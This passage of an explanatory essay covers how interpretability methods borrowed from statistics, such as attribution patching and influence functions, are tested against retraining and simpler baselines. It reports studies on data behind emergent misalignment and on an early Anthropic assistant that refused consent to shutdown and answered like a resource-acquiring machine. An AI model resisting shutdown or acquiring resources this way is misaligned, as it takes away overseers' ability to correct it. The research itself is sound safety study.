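The linear method can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the linear method overstates the decrease by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

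Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, not to curvature at the patched component. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for local curvature alone made the estimates worse. They propose calculating the second-order term for the whole network and dividing its size by the size of the linear estimate. A ratio near 1 or above means the linear estimate is unreliable.

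In the attention example this ratio is about 4, a clear warning. Adding the second-order term once raises the estimated drop from 0.02 to only 0.10, because the curve bends too much over that distance. Splitting the change into five equal parts and correcting each gives 0.92, close to the true 0.88. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Wang's five-part version reduced the error by up to 82%.

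These corrections apparently need a separate calculation for each component, and each one takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Exact patching takes only one forward pass per component, so it seems the simpler choice for checking a few suspected components.

### Judging an approximation

The best place to test an approximation is a model small enough for the exact calculation. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64-pixel images of digits so they could compute the full curvature matrix. They introduced the simplifications behind K-FAC one by one. After each, they measured the error in the curvature and how well the influence scores predicted the results of retraining on random halves of the data. Each setting took about 5,000 retrainings.

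More accurate curvature generally gave better predictions, but the largest errors in the curvature weren't always the most harmful. The table shows each simplification's share of the total curvature error and of the total loss in prediction quality, for a network with eight layers:

| Simplification | Share of error after 10 passes through the data | Share of lost quality after 10 passes | Share of error after 1,000 passes | Share of lost quality after 1,000 passes |
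|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the Gauss–Newton matrix | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Separate the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% (a slight gain) | 51% | 9% |
| Replace EK-FAC with K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Restoring the links between layers would probably help more than improving EK-FAC's directions within each layer, although the curvature error after 1,000 passes, on its own, suggests the opposite. The differences between the methods also shrank as training went on, so these are shares of a smaller loss.

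A result from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC's correction didn't clearly improve attribution in language models similar to GPT-2, so they used plain K-FAC. They worked with compressed gradients and judged the scores differently, by whether the top examples contained the relevant grammar or fact. Still, the correction may not justify an extra pass over the data in such models.

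Whether an error in the estimates matters depends on how they are used. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares linear estimates of the effects of connections between components with the results of exact patching. The estimates were about twice as large as the true effects, and the fit was weak (*R*² = 0.27). Doubling every estimate wouldn't change which connections a researcher examines first, but the weak fit could. If the estimates were used to divide a licence fee, the doubling alone would commit a developer to paying out twice the available money.

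Researchers who use patching can also check the decision on the full-sized model. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the fast estimate and run exact patching on the top candidates, which removes false alarms. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. Influence functions have no check that takes so little compute, because the exact comparison requires retraining the model many times.

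## Test the method against retraining and against simpler methods

Retraining a model many times takes a lot of compute, but several research groups have done it to find out whether influence scores identify the right data. Their experiments compare a method's output with a *ground truth*, an answer obtained without using the method. They also compare the method with a baseline on the same cases.

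A method that agrees well with the ground truth adds nothing if the baseline agrees just as well, and a method that beats the baseline can still perform poorly. For example, if 100 photographs in a training set have the wrong label, a method that finds 10 of them misses 90, even though it beats a baseline that finds 5.

### Removing data with a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues made their ground truth by controlling what went into the training data:

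1. They collected the training sentences with a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself").
2. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They computed influence scores for those questions in the first model, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

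The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They tested K-FAC, TrackStar (which estimates curvature more roughly), and *gradient similarity* (which ignores curvature). Their baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

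The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Example of the rule | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% | Below K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% | Below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% | About equal to K-FAC |
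| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% | 100% |

The design almost guarantees BM25's perfect score on reflexives. The two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one score from the other amounts to searching for that pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues had also used a word search to decide which sentences had the property.

Many of K-FAC's apparent mistakes were reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In practice, users rarely have a matching incorrect sentence to subtract, and without one, K-FAC did much worse on reflexives and on words like "anymore".

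Facts were harder. The best influence method, again judged by its top ten sentences, reached 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Among the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten for the Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

The ground truth was also weaker for facts. The Wikipedia model got 659 of the tested facts right, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got 398 of those right. The second model also got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong, so some of the 261 it lost may have changed for reasons other than the missing sentences.

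BM25 scored below the influence methods on facts, but ranking by the difference between two scores put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so the search no longer favors sentences about Paris over sentences about other French cities. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. They also cite two earlier studies in which BM25 beat influence methods at finding sentences that state a fact.

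### Sentences that state a fact and sentences that teach it

One of those studies, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024), introduced TrackStar and also tested it by giving the model one extra training step on a sentence and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 0.90% for TrackStar's top ten sentences and 0.41% for BM25's. TrackStar's choices even raised the probability more than sentences known to state the fact.

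Keyword search was better at finding statements of a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding sentences that changed the model. Which result matters depends on whether the user wants to cite a source or remove the text that caused an output. But the test of changes to the model favours TrackStar, because TrackStar's score is an adjusted version of the gradient dot product, which approximates the effect of one small training step.

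Retraining from scratch is a more independent test. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical patterns, using small language models trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and found the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They removed those 60,000, trained a new model from the same starting parameters, and tested it on sentence pairs they hadn't used to compute the influence scores. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest.

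Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern and all five sets of starting parameters. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected by BM25 lowered accuracy noticeably more than removing random ones for only one pattern.

For the five most common patterns, they also removed 60,000 sentences that directly contained the pattern. The table shows accuracy after each removal.

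| Pattern | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Direct examples | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
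| "This goose isn't bothering Edward" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |

This is strong evidence that the scores find sentences that affect the model, including some that a search for the pattern would not return. It also suggests that Sindlinger and colleagues' test was too strict, since it counted all such sentences as misses. The comparison with direct examples is less conclusive because many of those examples remained in the data after the removal.

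The size of the losses is also hard to interpret. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55.4% to 6.3%. A model that had only lost its knowledge would guess and score about 50%, so the removal apparently pushed this one towards the wrong answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had barely learned, the removal may only shift preferences about the test's sentence templates.

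Training all the models for this check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, compared with 190 for computing the influence scores. Few users would have enough compute to check their own results this way.

### Finding the data behind emergent misalignment

Grammar is convenient for testing, but alignment researchers mostly want to find the data behind harmful behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, makes a good test case because experimenters know which examples are bad, and repeating the fine-tuning takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

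In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of good and bad examples. The bad half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or faulty arithmetic. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the highest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model judge how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

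Ordinary influence scores depend on everything in the chosen answer. If a harmful answer about revenge also mentions identity checks and privacy law, many of the highest-scoring training examples may be about law. Kowal and colleagues' method, *Concept Influence*, replaces the loss with the strength of a concept, represented as a direction in the model's internal activity, such as one associated with "evil" answers. It then estimates how each training example affects activity along that direction.

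They compared it with two *projections*, which use the same direction but no gradients. *Vector Filter* measures how far a training example's activity points in the concept's direction. *Projection Difference* measures the same thing, then subtracts the value for the answer the model would have given by itself.

| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
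| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The two slower times don't include estimating the inverse curvature, so the full difference is larger.

Concept Influence was the best filter for the "evil" trait in the 7-billion-parameter model on all four datasets. The projection methods often came close when the bad examples resembled the test questions. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, which have little obvious connection to evil. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was best on two of the four datasets.

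The ranking of the methods also changed on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The small amount of training data may partly explain that low score, but Vector Filter also had the best results overall, at a twentieth of the cost.

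### When every example is bad

It is harder to find which of several thousand bad examples do the most damage. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each method of choosing which examples to remove. Their main baseline was WildGuard, an existing classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

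| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Influence scores clearly contained information that the harmfulness ratings lacked. They also did better than a language model that rated the examples on qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. But removing the worst fifth of this data would still leave a developer with a badly misaligned model, so the scores are more useful for studying the problem than for fixing it. Paulo and colleagues also could not explain what made certain examples influential.

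Plain gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, the corrected version of K-FAC, so most of the benefit didn't depend on curvature. But in Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests, K-FAC did much better than gradient similarity. The part of the formula that comes from robust statistics may therefore matter more when a model learns from scratch than in a short fine-tuning run, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

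The scores also transferred poorly between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered one model's data with scores from another, the effect was usually smaller than with the model's own scores. Developers therefore can't count on saving compute by calculating the scores on a small model and using them for a different one.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and a reward determines which ones it should give more often. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could earn a bonus for answers containing the nonsense word "QZXBT". The answers that received this bonus were the ground truth. If 500 answers received it, for example, the test would count how many of them were among the 500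 that the attribution method scored highest.

| Training run | Chance | Best attribution method | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 39.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

The last column comes from a control that ranks training steps by gradient size and uses no information about "QZXBT". In two of the three runs, it did as well as the attribution methods or better, even though those methods look impressive compared with chance.

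The training method explains why. The model answers each prompt four times, and training rewards each answer relative to the other three. If all four earn the same reward, they have no effect on the model. The bonus makes rewards differ among the four answers, which produces larger gradients. Both the control and the attribution methods mostly detected which steps had changed the model. These methods also used one combined gradient for all the answers in a step, so they couldn't tell those answers apart.

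Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer in a new set. In one run, ranking answers by gradient direction put an answer with the word above one without it 67% of the time. Ranking them by fluency, meaning the probability the model assigned to their words, did so 72% of the time. After adjusting for fluency, the figures for gradient direction in the three runs were 49%, 62% and 63%, where 50% is chance. With new answers generated from the second run's model, that run's figure fell from 62% to 53%, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

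The gradient for the nonsense word itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so attributing behaviour to individual words may work better than scoring whole answers. A single researcher ran this experiment on one small model, and a planted word is much simpler than a trait like sycophancy. The experiment still shows that a result far above chance can come from something other than the behaviour under study.

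### How to read a tie

If two methods perform equally well, a developer who only wants to filter data should use the simpler one. Judging the theory behind the more complex method takes more work, because equal performance can have several causes.

The test may have been too easy. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good advice with bad, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. They say the two methods filtered equally well, then say in the next sentence that EK-FAC filtered better, but WildGuard was competitive either way. Its disadvantage appeared only when all the advice was bad.

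The test may also have been too noisy, a problem that also affects experiments on removing single examples. With one training run per method, noise could easily hide a real advantage of a few percentage points.

A tie can also arise because the cheap method is a simplified version of the expensive one. In that case the theory may explain why the cheap method works. Kowal and colleagues derive the projections from Concept Influence in four steps:

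1. Replace the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all parameter directions alike.
2. Ignore the details of how a parameter change caused by one text affects the model's activity on another. This leaves the dot product of the concept's direction and the slope of the training loss with respect to the activity.
3. Replace that slope with the difference between the activity on the training answer and on the model's own answer. The result is Projection Difference.
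4. Leave out the model's own answer. The result is Vector Filter.

Chen and colleagues published Projection Difference in 2025, in work on "persona vectors", and Kowal and colleagues derived the method from influence functions the following year. As with the first-order Shapley formula, the borrowed theory didn't lead to the discovery.

The derivation is only partly convincing as an explanation. It discards the curvature, the main thing influence functions took from statistics, and its third step is a rough argument rather than a proof. Kowal and colleagues also found that the projections' scores correlated only weakly with ordinary influence scores, and concluded that the two methods measure different things.

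The derivation would be more valuable if it predicted when Vector Filter, which takes less compute, fails. Its last step suggests one such case. Suppose one training answer measures 5 in the "sycophantic" direction and the model's own answer also measures 5, while another training answer measures 3 and the model's own answer measures 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although only the second would teach the model to be more sycophantic. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own measurement from the training answer's, so it scores the examples 0 and 3 and ranks them correctly.

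This explanation fits the sycophancy results, where Projection Difference did best on two datasets and the original model was already somewhat sycophantic. But Kowal and colleagues suggested it after seeing the results. To test it properly, researchers would need to choose several new traits, measure how strongly the original model already shows each, and predict in advance where Vector Filter will fall behind.

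### Warning signs in a published test

Hand-picked examples are easy to produce and to overrate. Kowal and colleagues show the training topics that most influenced a single answer about revenge. Concept Influence picked out slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, while ordinary influence functions picked out legal terms, tax relief and food. On its own, this example shows little more than what the method can do in a favorable case, so they also removed the data on the top topics and retrained. Concept Influence again did better.

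Readers should also be cautious if the only tests use models built to suit the method. The Tracr networks described earlier had this problem, because most of them contain no interaction for a patching method to miss. Nautiyal's planted word, "QZXBT", is also a limited test. It can expose an attribution method's mistakes, but it can't show that the method is worth using, because a simple text search would find nearly every answer containing the word. A behaviour that shares no words with its cause would better test whether the method is worth using.

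Omitting a baseline is a more serious problem than losing to one, because readers can't tell what the method added. A weak baseline can be nearly as misleading. Dai and colleagues' keyword search looked for all the words in hundreds of test sentences at once, which is a poor way to find a grammatical pattern. A search for similar sentence structures would have been a stronger baseline. Paulo and colleagues say that better harmfulness ratings than WildGuard's probably exist for their task. Nautiyal recommends adding a control that uses no information about the behaviour, such as gradient size, and repeating the whole experiment with new training runs and newly generated answers.

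## Find people who know both fields, and the computing power

By 2023, influence functions had been used in machine learning for six years, but the largest network in the published work had only about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied them to a language model with 52 billion, roughly 170 times as many. The project brought a university group into a company, so it is a good case for examining whether borrowing a theory requires a *bridging researcher*, someone who knows the source theory and also works inside an AI laboratory or on its models.

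### How influence functions reached 52 billion parameters

Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had worked for years on approximating the curvature of a network's loss. He joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a visiting researcher. In his 2023 talk on the project, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse explained that two of his students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, were also working there and that Nelson Elhage of Anthropic built the core infrastructure.

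The theory came from outside the company. Koh and Liang had introduced the formula to deep learning in 2017, and Bae's PhD work had shown what the damped version estimates for a neural network.

For the approximation, the team used EK-FAC, another group's 2018 correction of the K-FAC method that Grosse and James Martens had published in 2015. The team first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline, because such a fast calculation seemed unlikely to be accurate. But it matched the standard iterative method in a small fraction of the time, and both did much better than plain gradients.

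The remaining problem was searching the training data. Searching all of it for one question about the model's behaviour, or *query*, would take about as much compute as training the model. The team tried preselecting 10,000 texts that shared words with the query, but this missed the most interesting texts, which were related only by meaning. So they instead searched about 10 million unselected texts. They computed each text's gradient once and compared it with about 50 queries, which took 10 million gradients instead of 500 million.

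Each query is as large as the model, so the team had to compress the queries to hold 50 of them in memory. They stored a simplified (rank-32) version of each query's matrices, which lost almost no accuracy. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million.

Anthropic supplied the models and their training data. Grosse supplied expertise in curvature, which is a different specialty from robust statistics, the field the formula came from. The project depended on ideas borrowed from research on training methods at least as much as on the formula.

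### What the large model showed

The team studied a conversation in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant was told that an experiment was over and refused to consent to being shut down. They looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced that answer. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, including Israeli coalition politics. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two were a science fiction scene with a ship's lonely computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

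The contrast was similar for a question about making paperclips, which the assistant had answered like a machine trying to acquire as many resources as it could. One influential text for the small model was just the word "paper" repeated many times. For the large model, the top texts were almost all about the dangers of advanced AI. The team also translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish. English texts had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest model they influenced the translations as much as they influenced the English original.

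A university group with only small models would therefore have missed most of the interesting results. But these results are only the formula's output, and the team did not retrain any model to check them. They also left out the attention layers and covered only pretraining, although the assistant had also been fine-tuned.

One finding did lead to a test. The team invented a fact, "The first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much different training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording the sentence hardly mattered if the name still came last. When the name came first, the sentence had no more influence than the name alone, which suggests that a model trained on the reversed sentence would not learn the fact in the original order.

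Other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on invented facts in one order and tested it with the order reversed. According to Grosse, the right answers were no more likely than chance. This failure is now called the *reversal curse*.

This result is one of the better candidates for a confirmed prediction among the six borrowings. The team published the influence scores before the fine-tuning experiment, and fine-tuning doesn't rely on the formula. The experiment could also have contradicted the scores, since the team had warned that real training might connect the two orders through processes the formula doesn't capture. However, there was no baseline, and plain gradient similarity might have shown the same sensitivity to word order.

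Grosse is now both an associate professor at Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution. *Roger Grosse*, a profile by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists both posts and a 2024 fellowship for work on demonstrating that AI systems are safe. In 2023 he described himself as only a visitor at Anthropic, so a temporary arrangement was enough for the influence function project.

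### Where the other borrowers worked

If dual posts were generally necessary, they should appear in the early papers for the other theories too. The table shows the affiliations on those papers, with the two stages of influence functions for comparison.

| Borrowing | Year | Companies | Universities and nonprofits | Authors with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, first use on deep networks | 2017 | None | Stanford | None |
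| Influence functions, 52 billion parameters | 2023 | Anthropic | Toronto, Vector Institute | Grosse, Bae and Anil |
| Bradley–Terry model | 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | None | None |
| Shapley values for training data | 2019 | None | Berkeley, ETH Zurich, Zhejiang, Illinois | None |
| Causal mediation analysis | 2020 | Salesforce | Harvard, Technion, Tel Aviv | None |
| Influence diagrams | 2019 | DeepMind | None | None |
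| Local learning coefficient | 2023 | None | Melbourne, Monash, Timaeus | None |

None of the other five began with a dual post, although affiliations on a paper can leave out advisory roles and part-time jobs. The nearest case is a follow-up, the 2021 paper on influence diagrams by Everitt and colleagues, which lists Eric Langlois at both DeepMind and Toronto.

The most widely used borrowing apparently involved no specialist either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues took the Bradley–Terry formula almost unchanged. Their main contribution was to make learning from comparisons work with deep networks, when the closest earlier systems had relied on simple tasks or hand-coded features. They adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip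 is obviously better. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Psychologists use a similar correction, called a lapse rate.

AI researchers can make small repairs to a theory by themselves. But the more serious problem with Bradley–Terry scores, that judges may want different things, received much less attention at first. A choice theorist on the team might have raised it in 2017. The problem mattered less then, when judges were deciding whether a simulated robot had done a backflip, than it does for political questions.

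Other teams did include people with the relevant training. One of Vig's co-authors was Daniel Nevo, a statistician at Tel Aviv University who works on causal inference. That may be why their paper included the warning about interaction effects that many later users of patching omitted. Lau and colleagues included mathematicians from Melbourne and an econometrics researcher from Monash. They also partnered with Timaeus, a nonprofit research group, so the specialists in singular learning theory found AI collaborators without going through a commercial lab.

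Everitt, Ortega and colleagues were all at DeepMind when they wrote *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), but they extended the source theory themselves. They proved the first test for when a decision maker could benefit from controlling a variable. The test uses only the arrows in a diagram, and proving it required no large model.

The first work on Shapley values for training data also came from universities. Jia, Dao and colleagues developed faster approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou of Stanford proposed a similar approach in *Data Shapley* (2019). They argued that valuing a source of data by how much performance falls without it does not divide credit fairly.

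Whether a project needs a specialist seems to depend on how much of the theory has to change. The Bradley–Terry formula fits in one line of code, and a competent engineer can use it after reading a page. Influence functions needed a new explanation of what they estimate and a new way to calculate it, and the local learning coefficient needed a new estimator. All six cases fit this pattern, but they are all borrowings that became well known, so the pattern may not hold for others.

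### Do dual posts produce better research?

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023), the largest study of the question, follows 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a company and a university on the same paper. Papers at top AI conferences received an average of 115 citations in five years if a company was involved, compared with 38 if none was. Most of this gap comes from differences between the researchers who work with companies and those who don't. Yue therefore compared papers that the same researcher wrote in the same year with a company team and with a university team, and adjusted for the university and the experience of the co-authors. The company papers still had 12% to 44% more citations relative to their field, depending on the statistical method.

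Yue rightly calls this a conditional correlation and not an effect. Suppose a researcher has two ideas in one year, which would earn 60 and 30 citations wherever she worked on them. If she takes the better idea to the company because it has more engineers, the company will appear to have doubled her citations. The company could also block publication of its weaker papers, which would raise the average citation count of the papers it does publish.

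Companies also choose whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. So comparing people inside and outside companies partly means comparing those who had already succeeded with those who hadn't.

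This selection can also make companies look harmful to researchers' work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that young, highly cited academics are the most likely to leave for industry, and that their work tends to become less novel and less influential afterward. The move may cause this decline, but if companies recruit people just after their best paper, their next few papers will usually be less successful wherever they work.

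Even a perfect estimate of the effect on citations would be little help in judging payoff, since critics cite a theory too. Yue notes that AI researchers treat company involvement as a mark of prestige, which may attract citations by itself. His citation data also stop at papers from 2017, before today's language models existed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with Big Tech funding are also more insular and more biased towards recent work. A funder who wants to know whether a borrowed formula predicts the results of retraining should ask for those results.

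Studies that measure novelty separately are more helpful. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that all-industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, while all-academic teams produced more novel work. Collaborations had the most impact overall, but their work was less novel than that of the academic teams. Influence functions followed this pattern. Academics brought in the unfamiliar theory, and a company made it possible to use it on a large model.

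Universities can produce most of the leading papers even when the average industry paper is more successful, because they publish far more. *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that papers written only by university authors have made up a stable majority of the 100 most cited machine learning papers since 2010. Industrial laboratories produced more of their leading papers with universities than on their own.

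Collaborations between academia and industry are not becoming more common relative to other AI research. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) classified about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Papers with both academic and industry authors usually made up 15–25% of each month's total. After adjusting for papers whose authors' employers were unknown, they found that the share was about 27% in 2021 and 28% in 2025.

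Maganur and Kejriwal emphasise that this is less than half of what would happen if authors chose their co-authors at random. That is a weak baseline, because people mostly write with colleagues who work nearby, and a comparison of authors at two universities would probably show a similar shortfall. The flat trend is more informative, because teams grew over the period and chance alone should have made them more mixed.

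### What a dual post costs

Few people hold posts at both a university and a company. Among authors with more than one affiliation, fewer than 5% have this combination, according to earlier research that *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites. The same paper points out that an academic with a company affiliation has a conflict of interest by definition, whether or not they act on it. For example, someone who develops an attribution tool for their employer has a reason to judge it favorably.

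The employer may also limit what the researcher can publish. Yue lists publication oversight committees, duties to work with product teams and pressure to turn discoveries into intellectual property. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in which those who moved to industry published less and patented more. A dual post should help, because the researcher can still publish with a university team. It won't help with results that can only come from the company's model.

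In Yue's data, company involvement also made papers more likely to be about computer science, engineering or language processing, and less likely to apply AI to medicine, biochemistry or physics. This could matter for borrowing because people who work with other disciplines are more likely to come across those disciplines' theories.

Researchers outside the AI labs are valuable as critics. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues, all at Singapore Management University, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature, fine-tuning that might not have converged, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Later experiments on emergent misalignment were more encouraging, so their result may not settle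 the question. But their third explanation would apply even with a lab's computing power.

### When a laboratory is necessary

Industry has most of the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers in AI, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. But most tests of a borrowed theory don't need the largest models. Pythia's public checkpoints were enough for the tests of singular learning theory on language models, and the experiments on emergent misalignment used similar-sized or slightly larger models.

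| Question | What a test needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Which components carry a behaviour? | The model's weights and many extra runs | Anyone with an open model and modest hardware |
| When does the network's structure change? | Checkpoints from throughout training | Outside groups, on models such as Pythia |
| Which fine-tuning examples caused a bad trait? | Weights, examples and repeated fine-tuning | Outside groups, at 7 or 8 billion parameters |
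| Which pretraining texts shaped a commercial chatbot's answer? | The chatbot's weights and training data | Its developer, or people the developer admits |
| Would the chatbot behave differently without those texts? | Another full-scale training run | Its developer, at great expense |

For attribution, training data can be harder to get than compute. A university group can download the weights of many capable models, and some funders offer computing time with their grants. But developers often release weights without the training text, which researchers need in order to find the most influential documents. Pythia is useful because both its training data and its checkpoints are public.

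The model size at which interesting patterns appear has probably fallen since 2023. Developers now train small models on much more text, and a good 7-billion-parameter model can do many things that required a far larger one a few years ago. Someone could check this by repeating the translation experiment on an open 7-billion-parameter model with public data. If English texts strongly influence its Korean answers, such a study no longer needs a laboratory.

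Some questions will still require the developer's help. A result from Pythia may not hold for a commercial assistant, which has gone through several further stages of training on private data, and only the developer can check. Even then, a permanent joint appointment may be unnecessary. The developer could invite a specialist for a few months, as Anthropic did with Grosse, or run an outsider's code on its own data and return the scores. Returning only scores would protect the data better but make surprising results harder to investigate. Grosse's team, for example, noticed the effect of word order by reading the highest-scoring texts, and then wrote new sentences to test it.

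## How funders looked for theory to bring in

A laboratory can invite a visiting specialist only once someone knows which theory it needs, but funders often have to decide before then. Some bring in people from many fields to look for ideas that apply to AI. They assume that nobody has identified the useful theory yet, and that someone trained in it will see a use for it after learning about alignment. Others state alignment problems in the language of one source field and pay its researchers to solve them, which works only if the funder understands the problems well enough to state them precisely. A funder can also back a single mathematical programme, betting that one framework will cover many problems and still be needed when it is ready.

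### Scanning fields for ideas

Nora Ammann, a researcher with a background in complex systems and philosophy, compiled a *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research*, with ten entries ranging from evolutionary biology to management theory. Some entries only name a field, while others contain a specific suggestion. One suggestion is that studying language might show how reliable but unproven systems tend to fail, because people understand each other well enough without any proof that links words to meanings. Ammann warned that the list favours subjects she happened to know, and thought the main obstacle to using political theory was that hardly anyone translates its ideas into mathematics.

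Ammann also co-founded Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Nora Ammann*. In 2022 PIBBSS ran a three-month fellowship with 14 mentors from alignment research and 20 fellows. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology and two from economics.

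The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, but little of it was written up by the end of the summer. The organisers also had trouble connecting the fellows' ideas to mainstream machine learning, which required new concepts and more technical knowledge than the programme had taught.

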